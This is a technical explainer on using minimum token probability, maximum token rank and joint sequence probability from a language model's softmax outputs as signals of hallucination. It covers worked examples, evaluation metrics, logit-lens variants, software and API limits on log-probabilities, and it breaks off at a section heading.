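# Minimum token probability, maximum token rank and joint sequence probability as signs of error in language model output

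## How a language model assigns probabilities, and what a hallucination is

A large language model writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, so the probabilities are available without extra computation. Language models also produce fluent statements that are false, and researchers and engineers have tried to use low probabilities as a sign that an answer may be wrong. Three of the simplest scores for this are minimum token probability, maximum token rank and joint sequence probability. The minimum token probability is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its answer. The maximum token rank is the lowest position of any token in the answer when the model's options are ranked from most to least probable. The joint sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the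 tokens in the answer.

Experiments on whether such scores track errors have had mixed results. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of model uncertainty on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. To understand how it could be weak, one has to know what the model assigns probabilities to.

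### From logits to probabilities

The units are tokens. A token is often a whole word, sometimes a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can write. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and it means nothing on its own. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one:

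pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, the prompt was "The capital of Australia is", and the logits were 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. They also must sum to one, even when every candidate is poor. A probability of 0.665 therefore means that "Canberra" scored higher than the other two candidates in this context. It doesn't measure whether any of the three was well supported.

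For a whole answer one needs the chain rule. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a softmax output from one step. If the model writes "Canberra" (0.665), then a full stop (0.9), then the marker that ends the answer (0.95), the whole answer has probability 0.57. The conditioning matters for error detection because a mistake need not lower the probability of any token after it. If the model had written "Sydney", the full stop might well have had probability 0.9 too, because the model computes that probability with "Sydney" already in place.

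### Temperature and decoding

Temperature is a number T by which the system divides all the logits before applying softmax. *Text Generation*, a set of university lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes a temperature below 1 as moving probability towards the frequent tokens. In the example, T = 0.5 raises "Canberra" from 0.665 to 0.867 and cuts "Melbourne" from 0.090 to 0.016. T = 2 flattens the distribution, so "Canberra" falls to 0.506 and "Melbourne" rises to 0.186. Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never their ranks.

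The system then picks a token using a rule called the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 the model in the example would answer "Sydney" about one time in four. Some errors are bad draws of this kind. Wiegmann and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of sampling, since each unlikely token has a small probability but there are so many that the system occasionally picks one.

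Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search, the usual method in machine translation, reduces this problem by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones.

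### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition includes two different standards, since an answer can be checked against facts about the world or against a document that the user supplied.

*Factuality* is agreement with the world. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Dammam, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a given source, and *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) states that an unfaithful output counts as a hallucination whether or not it is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that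 the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the FDA approved it in 2019. Alansari and Luqman describe a subtler case, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be true, but it is unsupported if the reference text does not contain it.

The literature also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", whose meanings have shifted. In the older usage, which Alansari and Luqman follow, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, an answer that fits the training data but has gone out of date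 is a factual error, not a hallucination.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the supplied source does not support, and each study's labelling rule determines which of these it counts. Agnimo and colleagues use the RAGTruth dataset, in which one unsupported span anywhere in a response makes the whole response a hallucination, even if the span is true. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, count only translations that are detached from the original. In one of their examples, a German sentence about moving into one's room and opening the windows was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They class a wrong name in an otherwise sound translation as a serious error, not a hallucination. A score that detects hallucinations well under one of these rules may do badly under the other.

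### Uncertainty is something else

Whether an answer is true or supported depends on something outside the model. Uncertainty is a property of the model's distribution, so one can calculate it without knowing whether any answer is right. Agnimo and colleagues define uncertainty over the model's whole distribution of possible answers to a query, and they treat a score computed from a single answer as a proxy for it. The minimum token probability, the maximum token rank and the joint probability are all proxies of this kind.

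Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is a common measure of uncertainty at a single step. It is zero when one token holds all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) uses entropy to analyze how closely uncertainty and error are related. At a given step, each token in the vocabulary would either be acceptable or state something false. If the model samples, its chance of hallucinating at that step is the total probability of the false tokens. Entropy is a sum over both groups, so some of it comes from the choice among acceptable tokens.

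If a captioning model is given a picture of a sofa and splits its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch", the entropy is log 2, about 0.69, and the chance of error is zero. If it splits its probability evenly between "sofa" and "bed" instead, the entropy is the same but the chance of error is one half. Xiao and Wang therefore claim only that a near-zero chance of hallucination requires the false tokens to add almost nothing to the entropy, not that entropy and the chance of hallucination have a monotonic relationship. Entropy can also be low when the chance of error is high, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a false statement.

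### How to judge a score

A hallucination detector gives each answer a single risk score, which should be higher for false answers than for true ones. Researchers flip the sign of a probability to use it as a risk score, since a low probability is meant to signal risk. To test a score, researchers collect answers, have people or another model label each as a hallucination or not, and compare the scores of the two groups.

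The usual summary of how well a score separates false answers from true ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of false answers flagged against the share of true answers flagged by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking their logarithms doesn't change it.

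The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the trade-off between precision, the fraction of flagged answers that are false, and recall, the fraction of false answers that are flagged. Its chance level is the share of false answers in the test set, rather than 0.5. This share can vary a lot even within one dataset, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without it. For one of the models that Agnimo and colleagues studied, the hallucination rate on RAGTruth was 0.27 among the shortest fifth of responses and 0.85 among the longest. An uninformative score would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.27 on the short responses and 0.85 on the long ones.

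A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Calibration is independent of AUROC. Halving every stated probability would make a calibrated system uncalibrated, but AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change. For free text, it is also hard to say which frequency the probability should match, because the joint probability belongs to one exact wording, and "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" share the probability of the correct answer. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, report that two earlier groups reached opposite conclusions about whether translation models are calibrated. One group had counted matches with a reference translation, and the other had compared the model's distribution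 with the distribution of human translations.

### Where the idea came from

Speech-recognition engineers were already estimating how reliable their systems' output was when Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, applied the practice to a tool that suggests the next few words to a human translator. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a suggestion was correct, using features of the source sentence, the search and the translation model. The translation model's own probability was the most useful single feature, and used alone it gave an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. They counted a suggestion as correct only if it matched an existing translation word for word, which is a very different test from whether a statement is true. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Machine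 Translation*, then applied sequence probabilities to machine translation.

In neural translation, the probability a model assigns to its output still correlates with quality, but the strength of the correlation varies. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each translation and compared the result with ratings by professional translators. The correlation was 0.647 for Romanian to English but only 0.208 for English to German, where nearly all the translations were good and so the ratings varied little. Guerreiro and colleagues used the same average to detect hallucinations and found it the best of the detectors that need no reference translation, though they tested only one German–English model.

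Xiao and Wang linked entropy to hallucination in tasks other than translation. They trained four image-captioning models and computed the entropy at each step where a model named an object or an action. For actions, they checked 400 captions per model by hand. Where the entropy was 0.8 or less, three of the models named no unsuitable actions, and 3% of the fourth model's actions were unsuitable. Above 4.0, the rates ranged from 22% to 44%. Objects followed the same pattern. They also had annotators judge sentences from a model that turns Wikipedia tables into text, using the 5% of sentences with the highest average entropy, 5% from the middle and the 5% with the lowest. The shares faithful to the table were 41%, 79% and 99%. Only 46% of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, so entropy was partly detecting sentences that had gone wrong altogether, which is easier than finding one false claim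 in good prose.

They also split the uncertainty in two by training several copies of each captioning model. The average entropy of the copies (*aleatoric* uncertainty) reflects ambiguity in the data, and disagreement among the copies (*epistemic* uncertainty) reflects uncertainty about the model itself. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36) than average entropy did (0.13 to 0.30), though neither correlation is high. When they penalised disagreement during beam search, the share of hallucinated objects in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned about a tenth fewer objects. All of these measurements concern the distribution at a step, not the probability of the token the model then wrote, so they support the three statistics only indirectly.

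Averaging log-probabilities over a sentence can also hide errors, as two Estonian–English translations from Fomicheva and colleagues show. Raters gave one translation 62 points out of 100 and the other 1 point, but the average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the worse translation had a slightly higher average. In that translation, the model had given very high probabilities to common function words and low probabilities to content words, and the two cancelled out in the average.

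## Computing the three statistics from softmax outputs

An average over all the tokens can hide one bad word, as in the Estonian translations. The minimum token probability and the maximum token rank avoid this by using only the worst token, while the joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens.

Let pₜ be the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at step t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Let rₜ be the rank of that token, which is one plus the number of vocabulary tokens with a higher probability at the same step. For an answer of n tokens, the minimum token probability m, the maximum token rank R and the joint sequence probability P are

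m = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

R = max(r₁, …, rₙ)

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A detector treats a low m, a high R or a low P as a sign of risk.

Each pₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote, which isn't always the most likely one. Some detectors use the probability of the most likely token instead. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), for instance, averages this probability across steps and calls the result token confidence. The two probabilities are the same under greedy decoding but can differ widely under sampling.

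### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." with one token for each word and one for the full stop. The natural logarithms are in the third column.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | −0.1054 | 1 |
| capital | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 1 |
| of | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 1 |
| Australia | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 1 |
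| is | 0.97 | −0.0305 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | −1.2040 | 2 |
| . | 0.92 | −0.0834 | 1 |

The minimum token probability is 0.30, the maximum token rank is 2, and the joint probability is about 0.222. "Sydney" has rank 2, so exactly one token was more likely at that step. If "Canberra" had probability 0.60 and "Melbourne" the remaining 0.10, greedy decoding would have written "Canberra", so the error came from sampling.

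Multiplying seven probabilities causes no trouble, but the product of several hundred can be too small for a computer to represent. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that language models use log-probabilities to avoid this problem, called numerical underflow. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the tokens of a longer answer were on average as likely as those in the Sydney sentence, the product would round to zero after about 480 tokens, and all longer answers of this kind would have the same score. The sum of the logarithms at that length is about −103, which a computer stores easily.

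The procedure is therefore as follows:

1. For each token of the answer, keep the logits of the whole vocabulary at that step.
2. Compute the log-probability of the written token as log pₜ = z − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z is its own logit. Subtract the largest logit from all of them first, so that the exponentials can't overflow. This leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. Count the logits that are larger than the written token's and add one. This is the rank. Softmax preserves order, so the logits are enough.
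4. Take the smallest log-probability, the largest rank and the sum of the log-probabilities.
5. To report m and P as probabilities, exponentiate the smallest log-probability and the sum.

In the example the sum is −1.505, and exp(−1.505) is 0.222. Taking the exponential is unnecessary for ranking answers by risk. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), a paper on hallucination detection, uses the largest value of −log p in each sentence, which equals −log m. For the Sydney sentence it is 1.204.

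The table leaves out the marker that ends the answer. Jurafsky and Martin note that without an end marker, probabilities sum to one over the sentences of each length instead of over all sentences. The value 0.222 is therefore the probability that the answer *begins* with these seven tokens. If the end marker had probability 0.95, the probability of this exact answer would be 0.211. The minimum probability and maximum rank would stay the same, but an unlikely end marker could change them, so one has to include it for every answer or for none.

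### Perplexity and entropy

Researchers usually compare the three statistics with perplexity and entropy. Perplexity corrects for the tendency of the joint probability to fall as answers get longer. It is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ) = P^(−1/n)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.807 and the perplexity is 1.24. Jurafsky and Martin interpret perplexity as a weighted count of the options at each step. In their toy language of three colour words, a model that gives each word equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". A perplexity of 1.24 therefore means that the next token was, on average, almost certain under the model.

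Jurafsky and Martin use perplexity to judge a model on a test text it didn't write, and they take a low value to mean a good model. A hallucination detector applies the same formula to the model's own answer and treats a high value as a sign that the answer may be hallucinated.

An average over tokens depends on how the model splits the text. In *multiple choice normalization*, a post on scoring candidate answers, the research group EleutherAI notes that two models can give every text the same total log-probability but different averages per token. Suppose another model split "Sydney" into "Syd", with probability 0.50, and "ney", with probability 0.60. The product of the two is 0.30, so the joint probability of the sentence would still be 0.222. But the geometric mean would rise from 0.807 to 0.829, and the minimum token probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. Two models with different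 minimum token probabilities may therefore give the same word the same probability.

Token entropy uses the whole distribution at a step. *SelfCheckGPT* computes it at every token and takes either the average or the maximum over the sentence. At the "Sydney" step the entropy is about 0.90, and it would be the same if the model had written "Canberra", because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model chooses. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" would, however, change the minimum token probability to 0.60 and the maximum rank to 1, if the other probabilities stayed the same.

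### How the statistics limit one another

The joint probability can never exceed the minimum token probability, because P is m multiplied by the other probabilities, none of which is above 1. Nor can it be lower than m multiplied by itself n times, because none of the probabilities is below m. So

mⁿ ≤ P ≤ m

For the Sydney sentence, the limits are 0.0002 and 0.30. The joint probability of 0.222 is close to the upper limit because nearly all the uncertainty is in one token, and the other six have a joint probability of 0.74. If all seven tokens had a probability of 0.30, the joint probability would be at the lower limit.

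Rank limits probability as well. If a token has rank r and probability p, then r − 1 other tokens each have a higher probability. Together with the token itself they hold at least r × p, and this can't be more than 1. Hence

p ≤ 1/r

An answer with a token of rank 10 therefore has a minimum token probability and a joint probability of at most 0.10. But a low probability doesn't imply a poor rank. If fifty tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.02, and none ranks above the others. A token with a probability of 0.30, like "Sydney", could have had rank 1, 2 or 3. Rank therefore adds the most information when the probability is low, since it helps to distinguish a step where the model had many comparable options from one where it gave another token a higher probability.

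### What each statistic discards

The minimum token probability is the probability of the least probable token in a response. CVS Health's *Minimum Token Probability*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes it as a detector of the "weakest link" and says it is robust to long responses made up mostly of high-probability tokens. This helps when an answer contains one wrong name among many predictable words. But an answer with one token at 0.30 and the rest near 1 has the same minimum as an answer in which every token has a probability of 0.30, even though the model's confidence in the second answer is far lower.

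The maximum token rank does not show how much less probable the written token was than the tokens ranked above it. "Sydney" would have rank 2 if its probability were 0.49 and that of "Canberra" 0.51, but also if they were 0.001 and 0.998. Under greedy decoding the rank is uninformative, because every token has rank 1. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024) includes a feature that measures the gap. It subtracts the probability of the written token from the highest probability at each step and takes the largest difference. For the Sydney sentence this is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The detector in that paper gets its probabilities by running a second model on the finished text. A rank computed this way can exceed 1 even if the original model decoded greedily, because the second model may give other tokens higher probabilities.

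The joint probability uses every token but doesn't show which ones were uncertain. One token at 0.222 and six at 1 give the same joint probability as seven tokens at about 0.807. An engineer has to go back to the individual probabilities to find which word to check, whereas the minimum probability and maximum rank each come from an identifiable token. None of the three statistics depends on the order of the values, so an early uncertain token counts the same as a late one, even though everything after an early mistake may build on it.

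### Two readings of "maximum token rank"

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses all three statistics as features in a hallucination detector. It describes the maximum token rank as "the rank of the token with the lowest probability across a sequence", but its formula takes the largest rank over all tokens. Both readings give 2 in the Sydney sentence because the least likely token also has the largest rank, but in other sequences these can be different tokens.

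The least likely token in an answer may not have the largest rank. For example, at one step the three most likely tokens might have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, and the model writes the third. At another, five tokens might have probabilities of 0.10 each, and the model writes the sixth most likely token, which has a probability of 0.08. The remaining probability at each step is spread thinly over other tokens. If every other token in the answer has rank 1 and a probability above 0.08, the minimum token probability is 0.05, from a token of rank 3, while the maximum token rank is 6.

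The largest rank is never smaller than the rank of the least likely token, because the maximum includes that token. It is less clear which of the two ranks is the better warning. The token at 0.05 was chosen although another token was much more likely. The token at 0.08 was nearly as likely as each of the five above it, and all six might have been acceptable words. Using the largest rank therefore gives more weight to steps with many comparable options. The definition of R above still uses it because it fits the statistic's name and formula.

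Wang and colleagues also don't specify which token's probability their formulas use at each step. The rank formula only makes sense for the token that was written, because the most likely token has rank 1 by definition. It is reasonable to assume that the other two formulas also use the written token.

### The same statistics at every layer

Wang and colleagues compute the statistics at every layer of the network and at its final output. These models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, or unembedding matrix, to obtain the logits.

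In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced a technique called the logit lens, which applies these last two operations to an earlier layer. If h is the hidden state after some layer and W is the output matrix, then

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows that applying a model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate layer's hidden state amounts to setting the updates of all later layers to zero. Softmax turns the resulting logits into a distribution over the vocabulary, which gives the probability and rank of each token the model eventually wrote. The three statistics for that layer are the minimum probability, the maximum rank and the product of the probabilities over the answer. Llama-2-7B, which Wang et al. tested, has 32 layers, so this gives 96 numbers per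 answer instead of three, and a classifier has to learn how to combine them.

Ranks in earlier layers can vary even under greedy decoding, which is one reason to look at them. The token ranked first at the last layer may have ranked poorly halfway through the network, and Wang and colleagues found that the maximum rank fell steadily from layer to layer. They don't specify how they obtained logits from the layers before the last. The logit lens is the standard method, but anyone repeating their work has to guess whether they used it.

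The choice matters because the logit lens can be unreliable. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next token. They also found that the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. By comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. A poor rank at a middle layer may therefore come mostly from the lens, not the model's uncertainty.

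Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to the hidden state:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues trained these to make the distribution at that layer match the model's final distribution, so the training needed no labels for true and false answers. The tuned lens had much less bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens. Its statistics at a given layer show how well one can already predict the final output from that layer, and a false answer may be predictable from an early layer.

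The basic logit lens formula varies between papers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) includes the final normalisation, while *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies the hidden state by the output matrix directly. Leaving out the normalisation changes the probabilities, and it can also change the ranks because the normalisation usually has learned weights. *TriLens* (2026) keeps the normalisation and also applies the lens separately to the updates from each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. It then uses the entropy of each distribution, which doesn't depend on which token was written.

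### Ready-made software

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package from CVS Health that computes many uncertainty scores for language model answers, including the minimum token probability and the joint probability, called sequence probability in the package. Both can be computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, without generating more answers. The package reports scores as confidence from 0 to 1, so low values indicate a higher risk of error.

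Its minimum token probability is the same as m. CVS Health's *Sequence Probability* defines the joint probability score as the plain product of the token probabilities. But CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.white_box.WhiteBoxUQ*, the reference page for the code that computes it, lists a setting called `length_normalize`, which applies to this score and is on by default. With the default, the Sydney sentence would score 0.807, the geometric mean, instead of 0.222, the product. An engineer who flagged every answer below 0.5 would therefore accept the sentence unless they set `length_normalize=False` to get the product. The package also has a separate score for the geometric mean, but CVS Health's *Length-Normalized Sequence Probability* says that a future version will replace it with the `length_normalize` setting.

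UQLM also computes entropy-based scores from a short list of the most likely tokens. CVS Health's *Minimum Token Negentropy* describes one that computes the entropy over this list at each step, converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest value. The list has 15 tokens by default, while Belrose and colleagues put vocabularies at 50,000 to over 250,000, so the result only approximates the full entropy. None of the ten scores on the reference page uses ranks, so an engineer who wants the maximum token rank has to count the larger logits at each step, as in the procedure above.

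## Getting usable probabilities from a model

Computing the three statistics starts with the logits for the whole vocabulary, which anyone running an open-weight model can read directly. A company that sells access through an API may choose to return no probabilities, or only the log-probability of each generated token and a short list of alternatives. The generation settings can also change the probabilities.

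### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

OpenAI returns log-probabilities on request, but only for some models and settings. According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for the interface OpenAI recommends, an answer can include each token's log-probability and a list of likely alternatives with theirs. The response has no field for rank, so a developer has to find the output token's position in the list. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of five alternatives per token. The limit is now 20, and a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for 20 works with GPT-4.1 nano.

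The main restriction on requesting log-probabilities applies to reasoning models, which write intermediate text before the answer. Developers control the amount of this text with a setting called reasoning effort, and on some models the value "none" turns the text off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a request for log-probabilities only at "none", and the older GPT-5 models return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule for the GPT-6 family, so developers must remove the request at any other effort. The position in November 2026 was as follows:

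| OpenAI models | Reasoning effort "none" | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | no | no |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | yes, by default | only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | yes, but the default is "medium" | only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | no | no, if the GPT-6 rule still holds |

OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, so for hard questions customers are most likely to choose models that don't provide log-probabilities. Developers can get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra by turning reasoning off. But the scores then apply to an answer written without reasoning, which may differ from the one the model would have given with reasoning on.

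Developers also report that some requests that should work fail. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probabilities of the written tokens, but all except GPT-5.1 failed with a server error when the developer requested two or more alternatives. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The minimum and the joint probability require only the log-probabilities of the written tokens, but the rank requires the alternatives, so it is the first of the three statistics to become unavailable.

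LangChain, which publishes software for building on language models, documents a setting for Google's models that returns log-probabilities for 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface may not offer this setting. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through that interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that it did not yet support them. It is therefore sensible to send a test request to the exact model and interface to be used before building the detector.

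Calling an open-weight model directly avoids these limits. An engineer who uses separate serving software has to check whether it returns the whole distribution, the rank or only a short list.

### What a list of twenty alternatives hides

The written token's rank is its position in the list, but if the token isn't listed, its rank could be 21 or 20,000. This especially affects the maximum rank, because a single unlisted token makes the answer's true maximum unknown.

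If the 20 listed tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step and the model samples at a temperature of 1, it has a 1% chance of writing an unlisted token at each step. Over 200 tokens, the chance of writing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. All answers with an unlisted token would have the same recorded maximum rank, "21 or worse". The AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so if 87% of both the false and the true answers fell into this group, the AUROC would be between 0.49 and 0.51 whatever the full ranks were. The limit does much less harm on short answers, because few of them contain an unlisted token.

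The limit can also affect the other two statistics. According to the documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library (*Class*, RubyDoc.info), the log-probability field holds a value if the token is among the 20 most likely. A 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum concerned log-probabilities of −9999, which look like placeholders for missing values. A program that treats −9999 as a real log-probability will compute a minimum and a joint probability of zero, however likely the other tokens are.

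An upper bound is a better substitute than −9999. An unlisted token can't be more likely than the 20th token in the list, and its probability can't exceed what remains after subtracting the listed probabilities from 1. If the 20th token has probability 0.0004, the unlisted token has at most 0.0004, and its log-probability is at most −7.8. Using −7.8 still marks the answer as risky, but lets its other tokens affect its score.

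Some interfaces may return the probability of the written token even when it is outside the list. In that case one can bound its rank as well. Let S be the total probability of the 20 listed tokens, and let p and r be the probability and rank of the written token. The tokens ranked from 21 to r each have a probability of at least p, and together they can't exceed 1 − S. Hence

r ≤ 20 + (1 − S)/p

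With S = 0.99 and p = 0.0002, the rank is between 21 and 70.

### Raw and processed probabilities

The softmax of the model's logits gives the raw probabilities. Before drawing a token, the system may divide the logits by a temperature and discard unlikely tokens, which gives the processed probabilities. A common way to discard tokens is top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

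In the Sydney sentence, the raw probabilities at the "Sydney" step were 0.60 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "Sydney" and 0.10 for "Melbourne". Applying a temperature to the other six tokens also requires their competitors' probabilities, so we assume each had a single competitor with all the remaining probability.

| Probabilities | Minimum ("Sydney") | Other six tokens jointly | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
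| Raw | 0.300 | 0.740 | 0.222 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.976 | 0.191 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.334 | 0.319 | 0.106 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |

Changing the sampling settings can affect the minimum token probability and the joint probability differently. At a temperature of 2, the minimum rises slightly while the joint probability falls by half, because flattening the distribution raises the probability of the one unlikely token and lowers the probabilities of the six likely ones. Top-p truncation removes the alternatives to the six likely tokens, so each has a probability of 1 and the joint probability equals the minimum. A threshold chosen for one temperature or top-p setting is therefore wrong for another.

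Processing can also change which of two answers looks riskier. Suppose the least likely token of a second answer has a raw probability of 0.28, and 72 other tokens have 0.01 each. By the raw minimum, this answer is slightly riskier than the Sydney sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, its token rises to 0.92 because every alternative was much less likely, while "Sydney" falls to 0.196, so the Sydney sentence now looks riskier. Because the ranking can change, processed probabilities can give a different AUROC from raw ones. At a temperature close to zero, every written token has a processed probability close to 1, and the scores carry almost no information about errors.

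One can check whether an interface returns raw or processed probabilities by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities of two alternatives for the first token of the answer. In processed probabilities, the difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits, divided by the temperature. For "Canberra" and "Sydney", it is 0.69 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it is 1.39 if the probabilities are processed and still 0.69 if they are raw. A 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum was about GPT-4o log-probabilities that differed between runs, so small changes aren't evidence of processing, but a doubling is easy to recognise.

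Such a test needs a temperature setting that works. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 guides, temperature, top-p and log-probabilities are available only when reasoning effort is "none". One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that GPT-5 models used to reject any top-p other than 0.98, and suspects that OpenAI may now ignore the setting instead. If so, top-p truncation may still apply when a developer thinks it is off.

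### When the rank carries information

Under greedy decoding, every token has final-layer rank 1, so the maximum rank has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The minimum and joint probabilities still vary, because the most likely token can have a probability of, for example, 0.99 or 0.30.

Under sampling, the maximum rank does vary, but it depends heavily on length and temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the most likely token has a probability of 0.90 at every step, and a single other token has the remaining 0.10. A sampled answer of 50 tokens then has only a 0.5% chance of a maximum rank of 1, meaning that every token was the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is 54%. Truncation also caps the rank. If a system keeps only the five most likely tokens at each step, the maximum rank can't exceed 5.

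Beam search can produce ranks above 1 without random sampling. In the earlier example with the tokens A and B, it would find the most probable complete answer, whose first token has rank 2. The rank is a doubtful sign of error here, because the answer with the poorer rank has the higher joint probability.

A developer's settings can also make greedy decoding select a token other than the model's most probable one. OpenAI's older chat interface has a setting that makes specified tokens more or less likely, and an extreme value bans a token. If a developer banned "Canberra", greedy decoding would write "Sydney", which has rank 2 and a probability of 0.30 in the raw distribution but rank 1 and a probability of 0.75 in the processed one. Penalties on repeated words can have the same effect. Anyone who finds ranks above 1 under greedy decoding should check for such settings before treating those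 ranks as a sign of doubt.

Ranks also carry information when a model scores text it didn't write.

### Which tokens to score

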